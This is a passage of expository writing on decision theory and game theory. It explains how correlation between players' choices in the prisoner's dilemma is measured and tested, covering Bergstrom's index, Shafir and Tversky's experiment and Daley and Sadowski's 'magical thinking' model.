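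These are Buhler's equations for p and r, with the index a in place of α and the share of cooperators x in place of Γ, so the conditions for success are also the same. Under Table B, cooperators earn more than defectors when a exceeds (1 + x)/(3 + x). If a stays at 0.4 and the more successful type reproduces faster, cooperators spread when they make up less than a third of the population and decline when they make up more.

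The index can arise without any similarity in reasoning. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza pointed out in 1982 that family, social structure and habit make random meetings rare in nature. Bergstrom calculates the index for relatives and connects it to William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, which explains how helping can spread among relatives who share genes. He also considers players who choose partners using imperfect labels, so that apparent cooperators pair with each other, as do apparent defectors. The table below assumes that 80% of each type carry the correct label.

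| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' partners who cooperate | Defectors' partners who cooperate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The labels are equally accurate in every row, but the index doubles when the population is evenly divided. The index also depends on the pairing rules. Sobkowicz changes one rule so that cooperators always refuse apparent defectors, even when the cooperators are themselves mislabeled. The index then approaches 0.6 as defectors become rare, whereas it approaches zero under Bergstrom's rules.

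Anyone with the records can show that an estimate of this index is wrong. But a correct index may still be the wrong figure for a particular player. In the evenly divided population, a player labelled a cooperator meets a cooperator 80% of the time, whichever type she really is. If she knows her label, she should have p = r = 0.8, so her d is zero although the index is 0.36. Only a player who knows neither her label nor anything else relevant about herself should use the figures for the whole population. A causal decision theorist can accept the index, because switching one player's behavior after the pairing wouldn't change who her partner was.

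### People who seem to expect a match

Experiments can show whether people act on a belief in correlation. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) discusses one that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. Some subjects played a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player knew the other's move. Others chose second, knowing what the first player had done. These second players cooperated significantly less often, even when the first player had cooperated.

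If people cooperated mainly to return a favor, they should have cooperated most when they knew they had received one. An evidential reasoner would behave more as the subjects did. Her own choice may be evidence about Bob's while she doesn't know his, but once she knows it, p and r are equal and defecting earns her more. But the subjects may not have worked out what they would do in each of the two possible cases, and that explanation doesn't require them to have any belief about correlation.

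The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed in 2009 that people cooperate when the similarity they perceive between themselves and the other player exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. If s is the perceived chance of a match, then under Table B cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3s exceeds s + 5(1 − s), which means s is above 5/7. EDT gives the same threshold. A player who cooperates when she puts s at 0.8 and defects when she puts it at 0.6 behaves as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that her estimates are accurate. Testing whether players who put s at 0.8 match their partners 80% of the time also requires a record of the partners' choices.

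Daley and Sadowski ask what can be inferred from choices alone. Their model resembles Buhler's, with a credence α that the two acts are tied, but the chance that an untied player cooperates comes from how many players cooperate in equilibrium. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, h the loss avoided by defecting against a defector, and F the share of players who defect. The player cooperates when

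α > (1 − α)(Fh + (1 − F)g).

For Table B, g is 1 and h is 0.5. If players' values of α are spread evenly between 0 and 1, players with α above about 0.44 cooperate, so about 56% of all players cooperate.

Daley and Sadowski then describe the choices this model allows without mentioning beliefs. They state five conditions on how players choose across many one-off games:

- Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, changes nobody's choice.
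- No player jumps from strictly preferring one act to strictly preferring the other as the payoffs change gradually.
- If a player is willing to defect, raising g or h makes her strictly prefer to.
- If a player strictly prefers the same act in two games, she also prefers it in any game whose g and h are weighted averages of theirs.
- Players who need less incentive to defect are more sensitive to g, relative to h, when they are close to indifferent.

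The last condition is included because these players are close to indifferent in games where the incentives to defect are weak and most others cooperate. The gain from exploiting a cooperator then matters more often than the loss from meeting a defector.

The theorem states that players satisfy all five conditions exactly when the model can explain their choices, given a technical limit on how closely their values of α may cluster. The choices also determine each player's α uniquely. For example, suppose a player is indifferent when g = 1.5 and h = 0.5, and again when g = 0.5 and h = 1.5. In both games she is on the borderline between those who defect and those who cooperate, so F is the same. Her incentive to defect must also be the same, because she is indifferent each time, and this requires F to be 0.5. The incentive is then 1, so α equals 1 − α, which means α is 0.5.

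An observer can thus assign this player an α of 0.5 without asking what she believes, and she might not believe that the two players' choices are correlated at all. Suppose she is sure that the other player's choice is independent of hers, and that she enjoys cooperating. If she values this pleasure as much as the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection (2 under Table B), she will make the same choices in every one of these games. The theorem shows that α is unique *within the model*, but other models can fit the same choices.

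Further experiments can rule out some of these alternatives. Daley and Sadowski object that the pleasure would have to vary with the payoffs in a counterintuitive way, and that this explanation conflicts with other evidence. Shafir and Tversky's result is an example. Under Table B, a player with a bonus of 2 for cooperating would cooperate even after learning that the other had defected, since she would get 2 instead of 1. In *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”* (2016), Daley and Sadowski also show that their model differs logically from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity.

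But we can't tell from the choices in these games whether a player thinks she *makes* the other cooperate or takes her choice as evidence about somebody similar. Daley and Sadowski acknowledge this, though they treat the behavior as an error. Choices in other settings might help. Daley and Sadowski cite Ellen Langer's 1975 work on the illusion of control, in which people bet more on a coin about to be tossed than on one already tossed whose result they didn't know. The size of a bet is no evidence about how a coin lands, so an evidential reasoner has no reason to bet more before the toss.

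Even a sincere belief in mirroring could be badly wrong about the population. In the example where 56% of players cooperate, a player with an α of 0.5 expects 78% of partners to cooperate if she cooperates and 28% if she defects. If the experimenter pairs people at random, about 56% of partners will cooperate with cooperators and defectors alike. This result would refute a player's belief that her choice tends to pair her with someone like herself.

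Results from a single population wouldn't refute the estimate of a player who was unsure how cooperative people are in general and took her own choice as a clue. She is in the same position as someone tossing a coin of unknown bias. To test her estimate, one would have to compare pairs of players from many populations that differ in how cooperative they are, and the result would depend on which populations one included.
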